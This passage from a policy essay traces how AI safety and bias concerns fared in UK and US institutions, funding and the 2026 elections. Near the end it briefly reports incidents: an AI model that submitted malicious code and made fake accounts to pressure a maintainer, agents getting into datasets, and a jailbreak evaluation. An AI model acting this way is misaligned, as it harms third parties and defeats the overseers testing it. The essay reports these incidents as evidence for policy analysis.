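| Catastrophe or loss of control | Yes | No | No |
| Human rights | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fairness or bias, by name | Yes | No | No |
| Endorsed by the United States | Yes | No | Yes |
| Endorsed by Britain | Yes | No | Yes |
| Endorsed by China | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of the three texts was binding, so safety advocates lost a place on the agenda but no legal requirements. Hosts also choose subjects that suit them. Most of the countries that endorsed the New Delhi text have no advanced AI companies, so they have good reason to care more about access to computing power than about testing models they don't make.

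### Vance in Paris

In the best-known speech of the Paris summit, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, and that conferences on new technology tend to be "too risk averse", according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). The Spectator's *Read* began its transcript with his line that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The term "hand-wringing" works similarly to "doomer" or "Luddite", labels Vance did not apply to anyone, because it describes how worried people behave and leaves out what they are worried about.

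Much of the speech made more specific arguments. Vance argued that restricting AI now would "unfairly benefit incumbents", which is Andreessen's argument about bootleggers, and that Europe's privacy law left small firms choosing between endless legal costs and the risk of huge fines. Advocates of safety rules need to answer both points. Near the end, Vance also acknowledged that some safety concerns still mattered.

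The speech pleased people who already agreed with it, and their praise is weak evidence that Vance persuaded anyone. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, praised the speech as a "full-throated rejection" of precautionary regulation. Richards (2025), who works on technology policy at the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, welcomed a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue.

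He can't have caused the summit's lack of interest in risk either. Transformer's *Leaked* published a draft of the Paris statement, dated 30 January, twelve days before he spoke, that already "barely mentions AI risks". American policy had changed by then too. Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office and three days later signed another, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence".

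### Britain's institute

On 14 February 2025, three days after Vance's speech, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In the government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change". The same release announced a new team on criminal misuse and said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

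Outsiders disagreed about what had happened. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said he was "deeply concerned". The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* objected to the UK institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. The OECD describes the UK institute as "broadening its mandate". The institute gained work on crime and lost work on bias, so each account is partly right.

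Ten days later Kyle gave Parliament a slightly different account, saying that the new name fitted "the priorities they have always focussed on", according to UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). That isn't quite true, because one of the case studies the institute used to explain its testing methods in February 2024 was about bias in AI models.

In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that other programmes in his department would deal with bias. One was the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition that opened in 2023 with up to £400,000 in grants. By comparison, the institute's budget for 2025/26 was £66 million. Kyle also wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves", not only from people misusing them. So loss of control, the safety camp's central fear, stayed in the institute's mandate after "safety" was removed from its name.

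Except on bias, the institute's funding and research support Kyle's claim of continuity. In October 2025 DSIT, the department responsible for the institute, planned to give it £60 million a year until 2029/30, enough "to maintain current operations" (DSIT, 2025). The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, who study whether AI systems behave as intended, whether people can control a system that doesn't, and whether models can copy themselves. Recent publications featured on its website include tests of how good openly available models are at cyberattacks and a large study of how chatbots persuade people.

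### America's institute

The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards. NIST changed the institute's vocabulary before the institute was renamed. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had sent a new version of its agreement to the institute's outside partners. The old version had listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" among the skills NIST wanted. In the new one, NIST left out all three, along with work on labelling synthetic content, and asked for help in "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". Trump's January order had used almost the same words about flourishing and competitiveness, which suggests that NIST changed the agreement to match the order rather than because its scientists had changed their minds about fairness.

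In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", then gave the centre national security tasks. It would test models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers under voluntary agreements with companies, and look for hidden weaknesses in foreign models. It would also resist foreign rules that burdened American firms.

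One of the first major publications from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation was a September 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which people would have called safety research a year earlier. When testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

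| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| New name | AI Security Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Work dropped | Bias | Fairness, labelling of synthetic content |
| Work kept | Dangerous abilities, alignment, loss of control | Cyber, biological and chemical dangers |
| Work added | Criminal misuse | Foreign models, resisting foreign regulation |
| Money | £66 million in 2025/26, then £60 million a year | Up to $10 million in its first year |
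| Research since | Cyberattacks, persuasion | Weaknesses in DeepSeek's models |

The American institute was always much smaller than the British one, and its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had left in February, four months before the renaming. A loss of staff or influence in 2025 therefore can't simply be attributed to the new name.

### What "bias" came to mean

The White House published its AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race", on 23 July 2025. The plan instructed NIST to revise its voluntary guide to AI risks and "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". But it also said that developers often can't explain why a model produces a particular output. It proposed two things safety researchers had been requesting for years: federal research on understanding and controlling such models, and tests of the most advanced ones for dangers to national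 security.

On the same day Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It told federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", and gave diversity, equity and inclusion as its main example of an ideology that distorts models. The concern had a real basis, since in early 2024 Google's image generator drew America's founding fathers as people of other races. A government can reasonably refuse to pay for a system that gets history wrong, but neutrality is harder to test than accuracy because people disagree about which answers are neutral. In practice the order has been milder than its title suggests. Guidance from the White House budget office in December 2025 mainly told agencies to ask sellers for documents about their models and a way to report bad answers.

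"Bias" stayed in official use with a new meaning. Ethics researchers had used it for systems that treat groups of people unequally, such as a hiring program that marks down women. In these federal documents it usually means a political slant, often one that officials blame on attempts to correct that unequal treatment.

Federal attempts to override state laws followed the same pattern. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funds from states with burdensome ones. In the order, he cited Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination as an example of a bad law and claimed it might force models to give false answers. An executive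 order can't repeal a state law, and a year later California's safety law was still in force.

The concerns that survived were the ones officials could describe as an attack by a criminal, a terrorist, a foreign state or, in Kyle's letter, the model itself. They included present harms, since Britain's renamed institute took on more work against fraud and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Governments therefore did not simply keep the safety camp's distant dangers and discard the ethics camp's present ones. When a bank's software turns down too many loan applications from one group, there may be no attacker, only a company using a product in the ordinary way. Bias is therefore very hard to present as a security problem, and it had few defenders in either government after the word "safety" was dropped.

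### Three accounts of risk

Oldenburg and Papyshev, in *The Stories We Govern By*, studied how rival accounts of AI risk shape government policy, using one text to represent each account. They used the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Problem* for existential risk, Andreessen's manifesto for acceleration, and the research philosophy of Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute for the critical scholars, whom this comparison places in the ethics camp. They examined what future each text describes, who would win and lose in it, how AI fits into the history of science, and how much people can still change the outcome.

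The three texts disagree about almost everything, but Oldenburg and Papyshev found that each treats the future as settled unless people adopt its remedy. The first text predicts extinction unless governments build an "off switch" for AI development. Andreessen expects abundance as long as regulators don't interfere. Gebru's institute expects AI to entrench inequality unless the communities it affects get a say in it.

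Oldenburg and Papyshev then looked for the same habit of mind in official policy. Biden's 2023 order used a threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which models needed watching, which assumes that more computing means more danger. Trump's January 2025 order presents AI as a race and regulation as an obstacle to winning it. The European Union's AI Act sorts uses into risk categories in advance. Oldenburg and Papyshev would rather have governments record the harms that AI actually causes, try out rules on a small scale and revise them. They discuss the objection that nobody can learn from a catastrophe that leaves no second chance. They answer that most AI failures so far have been small and visible, but leave open whether that will continue.

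One text can't represent a whole camp, as they acknowledge. They also stretch the idea of determinism. A doctor who warns that an untreated infection will spread isn't claiming that the future is fixed, and all three texts contain warnings of this kind.

The bigger gap is the lack of evidence that the texts influenced the policies. Oldenburg and Papyshev write that it is "unclear how exactly these ideas enter" policymakers' minds, and suggest that someone interview the people involved. Until then, the study shows only a resemblance, which can mislead. For example, Oldenburg and Papyshev count bias among the British institute's subjects, although the government had announced that the institute would not focus on it.

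Boine argues in *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* that the stories policymakers tell themselves determine what AI regulation covers. The NIST agreement is one of the few cases where the route from story to policy is fairly clear, because officials repeated the president's wording within weeks. But they work for the president, so they didn't need to find the story convincing to repeat it.

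### The return of risk

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on 9 November 2026, brought back the word "safety". Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reported that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. The Call has far fewer signatories than the New Delhi declaration but is much more direct about danger.

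Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026). Any such framework would require agreement among governments.

Britain committed the most money. In October the government announced an extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute, equal to two years of its planned budget, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). It also promised £165 million for protection against biological threats and £130 million for two cyber defence projects, all under the heading "AI Security". A separate £10 million a year would fund research on how AI will change jobs.

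On 30 November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He published a letter that the AI Security Institute (2026) had sent him the day before. The institute had warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). This was the safety camp's main argument, and it came from an institute that had dropped the word "safety" from its name 21 months earlier. Burnham wanted the G20 group of large economies to reach an agreement in 2027.

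In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with at least one listed "precursor" trait, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Critics object to the definitions. The libertarian magazine Reason argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) that the bill would cover systems people already use. The objection is serious and has nothing to do with anyone's attitude to progress. A law meant to stop a future machine has to describe it by its early signs, so it also bans any existing products that show those signs.

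The other familiar objection is that a ban in one country leaves its rivals free to continue, which was also the strongest argument against a slowdown in 2022. Casar partly responded to the first problem in November, when he made a narrower ban, covering only AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Neither ban has become law, and the narrower one will also be hard to define, since programmers already use AI models to help write the software that trains new ones.

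### Weak labels or strong events

In September 2026, Trump called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax". Within three months, Britain, France and the United Nations had all asked for more control over AI, though the labels had not become any gentler. This suggests that ridicule from Washington is not enough to keep a concern off the agenda abroad.

Recent incidents better explain the timing of the October funding. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents got into datasets at Hugging Face. The same month, during a test by Britain's institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute described this in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the funding to growing concern over such incidents. A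 year earlier, before any of these incidents, the same government had planned only enough money to keep the institute running as it was.

That doesn't show that the labels had no effect. Britain was never their main audience, and its institute kept nearly all of its mandate throughout, so there was little to restore. A fairer test is the American federal government, where people who use the labels hold office. The administration did not join the Paris Call, but its wish to stay ahead of China could explain that on its own. The labels may also have wasted time. Governments spent most of 2025 and half of 2026 discussing opportunity and impact, and nobody knows whether they would have prepared better for the incidents of July 2026 if such worries had been more respectable.

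Fairness has not made the same recovery. When a model attacks a stranger's software, it makes the news within days, and a minister can respond with funding. Discrimination by software is usually discovered slowly, when someone compares thousands of decisions, and no single case looks like an emergency. If governments return to neglected dangers mainly after a shock, they will tend to neglect this kind of harm for longer, regardless of how people label those who study it.

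## Research grants and election spending

Private donors fund much of the independent work on AI risk, so people who want to dismiss a concern can usually point to a wealthy donor behind it. In 2026, AI companies and investors also spent tens of millions of dollars on American elections, and each side told voters about the other side's donors.

### Who pays for which concern

The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety research has been Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In a 2023 survey of the field's funding, Stephen McAleese counted about $336 million in AI safety grants from the organisation, roughly an eighth of everything it had given away. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend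 about $40 million on them over five months.

The Future of Life Institute received more than that from one person, Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. In 2021 he gave it tokens of a joke cryptocurrency called Shiba Inu, which the institute valued at about $665 million.

The AI ethics camp has relied more on large general foundations. Gebru's institute started in 2021 with $3.7 million from the Ford and MacArthur foundations and others. In October 2025, Ford, MacArthur and eight other foundations launched the Humanity AI coalition and pledged $500 million over five years. The pledge covers democracy, education, work, culture and security, so it could fund a project on musicians' rights as well as an audit of hiring software.

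| Funder | Sum | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $336 million | Safety grants made up to 2023 |
| Future of Life Institute | $665 million | One gift, at its value in 2021 |
| Humanity AI | $500 million | A pledge by ten foundations for five years |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | £66 million | One year's budget, including its own staff |

These figures aren't comparable enough to add up or rank, because one is money already spent, another is a promise, and the foundations may have included grants they would have made anyway. The biggest missing figure is what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. They don't publish it and might struggle to calculate it, because work such as teaching a chatbot to refuse to help with a bomb is both safety research and ordinary product development. Spending on much ethics research is just as hard to find, because universities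 fund it through the salaries of law and sociology professors.

In the survey of researchers described earlier, one participant complained that the safety groups had "money and presence". That was probably fair for most of the past decade. But $500 million over five years is $100 million a year, and Open Philanthropy's $40 million in five months would be $96 million a year at the same rate. Open Philanthropy's figure covers only technical research, so the gap between the camps may still be large, but the philanthropic totals no longer clearly show one.

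Some government research programmes are partly funded by private money. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) began a $20 million programme on fairness in AI in 2019, and Amazon paid half. In 2023 the NSF began a $20 million programme on safe machine learning with funding from Open Philanthropy.

### The cancelled science grants

On 18 April 2025 the NSF announced that it was ending grants that didn't match its priorities, including those on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and those on misinformation. By the end of May it had cancelled more than 1,500. The grants were originally worth over $1 billion, though universities had already spent part of that. Science education lost the most. Some of the money came back after researchers at the University of California sued and a federal judge ordered the agency to restore their grants.

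Many of the grants that the NSF cancelled had appeared in a report that Senator Ted Cruz published in October 2024. It listed more than 3,400 NSF grants, worth about $2 billion, that he said promoted DEI or "neo-Marxist" ideas. The news organisation ProPublica later examined the list and found that it included a study of how mint plants evolved, apparently because the application used words such as "diversify" and "female".

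This is the clearest case of a label moving research money. The label was "DEI", rather than "Luddite" or "doomer", and it was applied to subjects close to the AI ethics camp, such as unequal treatment and online falsehoods. It is hard to say how much of the lost funding was for AI research, because a grant on bias in medical software may count as medicine, computing or education. The safety camp's technical work had no comparable label. Three months later, the White House was asking for more research into understanding and controlling AI models.

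### Arguing from the donor

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that paid the salaries of fellows working on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics said the fellows would push Congress to focus on distant catastrophes and adopt licensing rules that favoured leading AI companies. Open Philanthropy had ties to two of those companies. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic.

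The reporting proved that people with one view of AI had bought access that others lacked. It didn't show that a fellow had changed a bill, and it couldn't show whether the catastrophes were likely. Still, it is a problem when a legislator's main source of technical advice comes through a single donor, even if every fellow is scrupulous. Two months later, Politico reported that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for another group of congressional AI fellows. Rejecting the first group's advice because of its funding would mean rejecting the second group's too, which would leave Congress with very little technical advice.

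In the best-known version of the charge, David Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to capture regulation. He was responding to an essay in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called AI a "real and mysterious creature" and admitted he was afraid of it.

The charge of regulatory capture has some merit, because Anthropic sells AI and backed California's SB 53, which cost it little. But capture is supposed to protect a company from competitors, and SB 53 does that badly. As Amodei replied, the law's revenue threshold exempts the start-ups Sacks was worried about, while Google, Meta and OpenAI have to comply. Sacks's complaint about the number of state laws was stronger, because a small company can be exempt from most of them and still have to pay a lawyer to check each state's rules.

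"Fear-mongering" also implies that Anthropic's founders don't believe what they say. They left OpenAI in early 2021 over disagreements about safety, before there was any state regulation to capture, which suggests they are sincere. They could still be wrong about AI and profit from the error.

A parallel charge is that the technology industry pays for optimism about AI. Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla compared the industry's funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. In 2021 they found that most of the computer scientists whose funding they could trace at four leading universities had taken money from large technology companies. Sacks has faced the charge personally. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that he still held hundreds of investments in technology companies, and his spokeswoman said he had followed the ethics rules.

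According to Common Dreams, five companies, including Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, retained 234 lobbyists on AI policy in six months. It puts this at one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress, but with 535 members it is one for every 2.3. Anthropic had nearly tripled its lobbying spending to $3.53 million and overtaken its competitor. Sacks had accused Anthropic of selling fear, but it was paying for access in much the same way as the companies accused of selling hope. The spending shows that all of them expect to gain or lose a lot from what Congress does, but it isn't evidence about whether AI will cure cancer.

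### Two networks of political committees

A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, launched in August 2025 with around $100 million. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also gave a large sum. The network supports light regulation of AI and a single set of national rules that would override state laws.

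According to The Washington Post's *Super PAC aims to drown out AI critics in US midterms* (2025), one of the super PAC's purposes was to "quash a philosophical debate" about whether AI could overpower humanity. Fortune (2025) reported that the super PAC's leaders, Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, spoke of a "vast force out there that's looking to slow down AI deployment", which expresses the same idea as the label "decel".

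A rival network called Public First started some months later to press for stronger safeguards. Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on the condition that none of it be spent on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Even so, a group whose other costs are covered can put more of its remaining money into elections.

The two sides' totals are as uncertain as the research figures. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) puts the amount raised by early July at more than $200 million, based on the groups' own numbers. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) gives a figure of $107 million in August, from a tracker of federal races, plus over $20 million for state races, mostly from Meta and Google. Up to late June, the supposed opponents of progress had spent more than the other side.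 Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, cites the publication Transformer's count of nearly $28 million from "pro-safety" groups and $22 million from "pro-innovation" ones. Those names are convenient, but each suggests that the other side opposes something nearly everybody likes.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future chose its first target, Alex Bores, in November 2025. Bores, a New York state legislator and former computer engineer, had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law, and was running for Congress in Manhattan. Vlasto and Moffatt called the act "ideological and politically motivated legislation" in a statement quoted in TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*. Bores said he had consulted OpenAI and Anthropic on the bill and removed outside safety audits because the industry refused to accept them.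 His account conflicts with the description of the bill as ideological.

The first advertisement, in December, was about AI. Slashdot's *Pro-AI Group Launches First of Many Attack Ads for US Election* reproduces the script, which accused Bores of creating "a chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation" and cost New York jobs. It also said that groups "funded by convicted felon Sam Bankman-Fried" were backing him. Bankman-Fried, who is in prison for fraud at his cryptocurrency exchange, had been a major donor to effective altruism. The script ended with a call for a national policy for safe AI, so the network presented itself as in favour of safety even in this attack.

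The second advertisement, in January, was about immigration. Bores had worked for Palantir, a data company with a contract from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out deportations. According to the script, he had made money from "enabling ICE, and powering their deportations". Bores replied that he had never worked on the ICE contract, and his lawyers demanded that the group withdraw the advertisement. Joe Lonsdale, a donor to Leading the Future, had co-founded Palantir. Vlasto answered that Lonsdale had given to the network's Republican arm, not the Democratic one attacking Bores.

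Vlasto told a City & State reporter that Bores wanted state officials to oversee AI to please his "ideologically motivated doomer supporters" (*Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12*, 2026). Readers of a magazine about New York politics are likely to know what that means. Voters watching television instead heard about deportations, a much more damaging subject in a heavily Democratic district. A later advertisement quoted by NBC News said, "Alex Bores' tech company works for ICE".

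Bores's allies used the same method. A Public First affiliate warned of "right-wing billionaires" trying to buy the seat. Fortune (2026) reported that three of the five advertisements in one break of a televised debate were about Bores. The first claimed that corporate interests had "bought and sold" him. In the second, a robotic voice introduced itself as an AI super PAC paid for by "Trump's megadonors". Bores had never meant to make AI safety the centre of his campaign, according to The Verge, but the committees on both sides made it central.

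AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* reports that Bores lost to Micah Lasher on 23 June 2026, with 35.0% of the vote to Lasher's 39.1%. Groups supporting Bores had spent about $19 million and Leading the Future about $8 million. The $27 million spent on this one primary is more than a quarter of what Humanity AI has pledged for an average year.

If Leading the Future wanted a friendlier member of Congress, its spending didn't achieve that. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and told both companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". He also supported a halt to new data centres, which Bores did not. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser who was about to join OpenAI, wrote that it wasn't crazy to argue that the network should have backed Bores.

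The attack may not have caused the defeat either. Lasher was the favourite and the chosen successor of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler. A committee backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million on him, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, said Bores had been polling in single digits until the attacks began. Calvin has reason to credit the attacks for Bores's rise, but other candidates also rise as voters get to know them, and $19 million of friendly advertising would help any candidate.

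The spending was meant to influence other politicians as well as win the seat. Bores told the Associated Press, in an article carried by Newsday, that it would deter other lawmakers, and Adam Kovacevich, head of the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, agreed that both networks were partly sending a signal to politicians. Deterrence is as hard to observe as self-censorship, but the visible evidence suggests that lawmakers were not deterred. New York's governor signed a weakened RAISE Act a month after Leading the Future named its target, and the month after Bores lost, Illinois passed a law requiring audits. Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* cites someone familiar with the network's strategy who said it was unlikely to attack another candidate on that scale.

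### November, and advertisements without AI

AI super PACs had spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate races by November, but little of it in races that could decide control of Congress. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes the cryptocurrency industry's similar habit of giving small sums to candidates who were going to win anyway, which rewards friends and produces an impressive success rate.

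Leading the Future spent heavily on one competitive race, putting $4.8 million behind Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline", and she lost. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) lists other defeats, including those of Senate candidates in Michigan, Iowa, Maine and Kansas supported by Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group. Public First did better in Colorado, where it spent $600,000 against a Republican congressman who lost to a supporter of AI regulation. In an Alabama primary, it had spent $960,000 on a Republican who went on to lose.

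Democrats' strong performance overall is a simpler explanation for these results than voters' views on AI, though Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress. Most Republicans in the closest races lost, whichever AI network had backed them. Voters' anger about data centres may have added to the swing, but Anthropic-linked support gave Republican candidates no obvious protection from it.

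Both networks mostly avoided mentioning AI in their advertisements, according to ArcaMax. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that AI-funded groups with names like Jobs and Democracy PAC ran advertisements in Texas that never mentioned it. Exceptions included the first advertisement against Bores and one in Kansas that praised AI and warned that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it "for their benefit". The group behind the Kansas advertisement spent only $81,000 on the race, and its candidate lost.

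Democratic candidates were much keener to raise the subject. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which Democrats ran advertisements about holding technology companies to account, at an estimated cost of $60 million. The group had found only two advertisements mentioning "Big Tech" between 2020 and 2024. It campaigns for tighter rules for technology companies and counts generously. Most of the advertisements were about the cost of living or corruption, and only some warned about AI itself. Still, campaigns test their messages before paying to broadcast them. If calling an opponent anti-progress had tested well, an industry with tens of millions of dollars to spend would surely have done it more often.

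AI wasn't a leading issue for most voters. Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, surveyed more than 6,000 people and found that AI had risen faster than any other issue but ranked 29th out of 39. That ranking alone is a good reason for campaigns to talk about deportations instead of AI.

### What moved the money

The election money followed from interests and beliefs that predated the campaign. Investors in AI companies wanted one national rulebook and fewer state laws. Anthropic wanted more rules, and Kovacevich thought Leading the Future might never have existed if Anthropic hadn't been promoting them. White said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that the fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". That competition explains the amounts spent better than anti-progress labels do, though many donors on both sides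 presumably believe what their committees say.

The money also did little to spread the labels. "Doomer" was common in 2023, two years before Leading the Future existed, and in 2026 the group's leaders used the word only when speaking to journalists. Lobbyists may use it freely with congressional staff, but those conversations aren't transcribed. The attack on Bores seems to have backfired among donors, since his allies raised $19 million, more than twice what his opponents spent. Brad Carson, who helps lead Public First, called the loss a "tactical defeat" but said the race had shown how much money the AI safety movement could raise. Kovacevich called this spin. He was right that the race was a defeat, but the amount raised supports Carson's point about fundraising.

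OpenAI changed its position during the campaign, and by June 2026 it had begun to support stronger state safety measures and mandatory federal reviews of the most advanced models. Carson claimed that pressure from Public First had made OpenAI distance itself from Leading the Future. By then the White House had also become more interested in regulating these models, which would give any AI company a reason to reconsider. In October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

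## "Anti-tech extremism" and the protests against data centres

Most of the AI-funded election advertisements of 2026 avoided calling anyone an enemy of technology. But in reports they did not expect the public to read, American police and intelligence analysts warned each other about "anti-tech violent extremism", a category that includes arsonists and, in places, people who go to protests. Being put in this category may bring someone to the attention of counterterrorism officers, a more serious consequence than losing some credibility by being called a doomer.

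WIRED revealed the category on 26 May 2026, after obtaining more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports by the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and fusion centres. Fusion centres are offices where local, state and federal police share intelligence, and they spread across the country after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

### What the analysts wrote

Computing's *US agencies cite 'anti-tech extremism' amid AI backlash* describes an assessment in which New York City's Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau warned that fast progress in AI might bring "large-scale protests" within five years, along with "anti-tech violent extremist activity". The assessment put protest, a constitutional right, in the same warning as violent crime. Analysts in Virginia expected anti-government extremists who believed conspiracy theories to watch technology sites or do "pre-operational planning" there.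 Others worried about online hostility towards technology executives, or about attacks on data centres and power systems.

The analysts seem to have grouped people by what they oppose rather than by what they believe or have done. Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried* describes a category that covers murder cases as well as town halls and budget meetings. The documents treat behaviour such as taking photographs, observing security arrangements and attending demonstrations as suspicious. Android Authority's *Anti-AI activism might land you on a law enforcement watchlist* (2026) adds monitoring data centres, which a local reporter or a worried neighbour might also do.

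A week after WIRED's report, The Intercept's *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI* (2026) described a bulletin that showed how analysts reached such judgements. The Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, a fusion centre inside Philadelphia's police department, had sent it to other agencies in December 2025. The analysts thought that extremists were "likely interested in targeting" AI data centres in the region, which had about 16 and proposals for three more.

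They held this view with "medium confidence" and admitted to "a lack of specific information on plans", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly police said anti-AI posts on social media suggest data centers could*. The newspaper could not independently verify the bulletin. A police spokesman would not discuss it, but said such assessments were not meant "to characterize lawful activity or constitutionally protected speech as criminal conduct".

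Much of the evidence came from online posts and comments. One user wanted to "burn down" data centres. An anarchist blog called for a "Butlerian Jihad Against AI", after the revolt against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels, and illustrated the call with a drawing of an old computer stuck with arrows. Commenters on a meme about feeling morally obliged to sabotage data centres discussed a proposed Amazon site as a "potential target". The Intercept found other copies of the meme that did not refer to any particular building. The analysts also cited online talk of methods ranging from hoax emergency calls to nuclear material.

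They then listed signs that the threat might be increasing, which included small acts of vandalism but also "more disruptive First Amendment activity", online calls for boycotts, and "extensive criticism of higher utility bills".

### The attacks that did happen

Some of what the analysts feared has happened. In November 2025, two weeks before the Philadelphia bulletin, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a reported threat from someone who had been associated with the protest group Stop AI. In April 2026, a man allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the gate of Sam Altman's house. The same month, someone fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre and left a note reading "No data centers". Kaczynski had already shown that one man acting on a theory about technology can carry out deadly attacks for 17 years before he is caught.

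Police are supposed to prevent attacks as well as investigate them. An officer who treats a petrol bomb in California and gunfire in Indiana as unrelated local crimes may miss a common motive, and a shared category helps colleagues in different states compare cases. Photographing a building's guards is legal, but a careful attacker would do it too. The Philadelphia list can also be read as describing a region's mood rather than any one person. An attack is probably more likely in a town that is furious about a data centre than in one that has never heard of one.

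The documents nevertheless put very different kinds of conduct together.

| Conduct that appears in the documents | Position in American law |
|---|---|
| Arson, explosives, hoax emergency calls, vandalism | Crimes |
| Writing that somebody should burn down data centres | Usually protected, unless it is a real threat or likely to cause immediate violence |
| Photographing a site or watching its guards | Generally legal from a public place |
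| Protesting, boycotting, complaining about electricity bills | Protected |

The lower rows are nearly useless for finding the people in the top one. In a Gallup poll published in May 2026, 71% of Americans opposed a data centre in their area. Suppose that everybody who would attack a data centre is also against having one nearby. Learning that a person is against it then multiplies the chance that they are an attacker by

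1 ÷ 0.71 = 1.4

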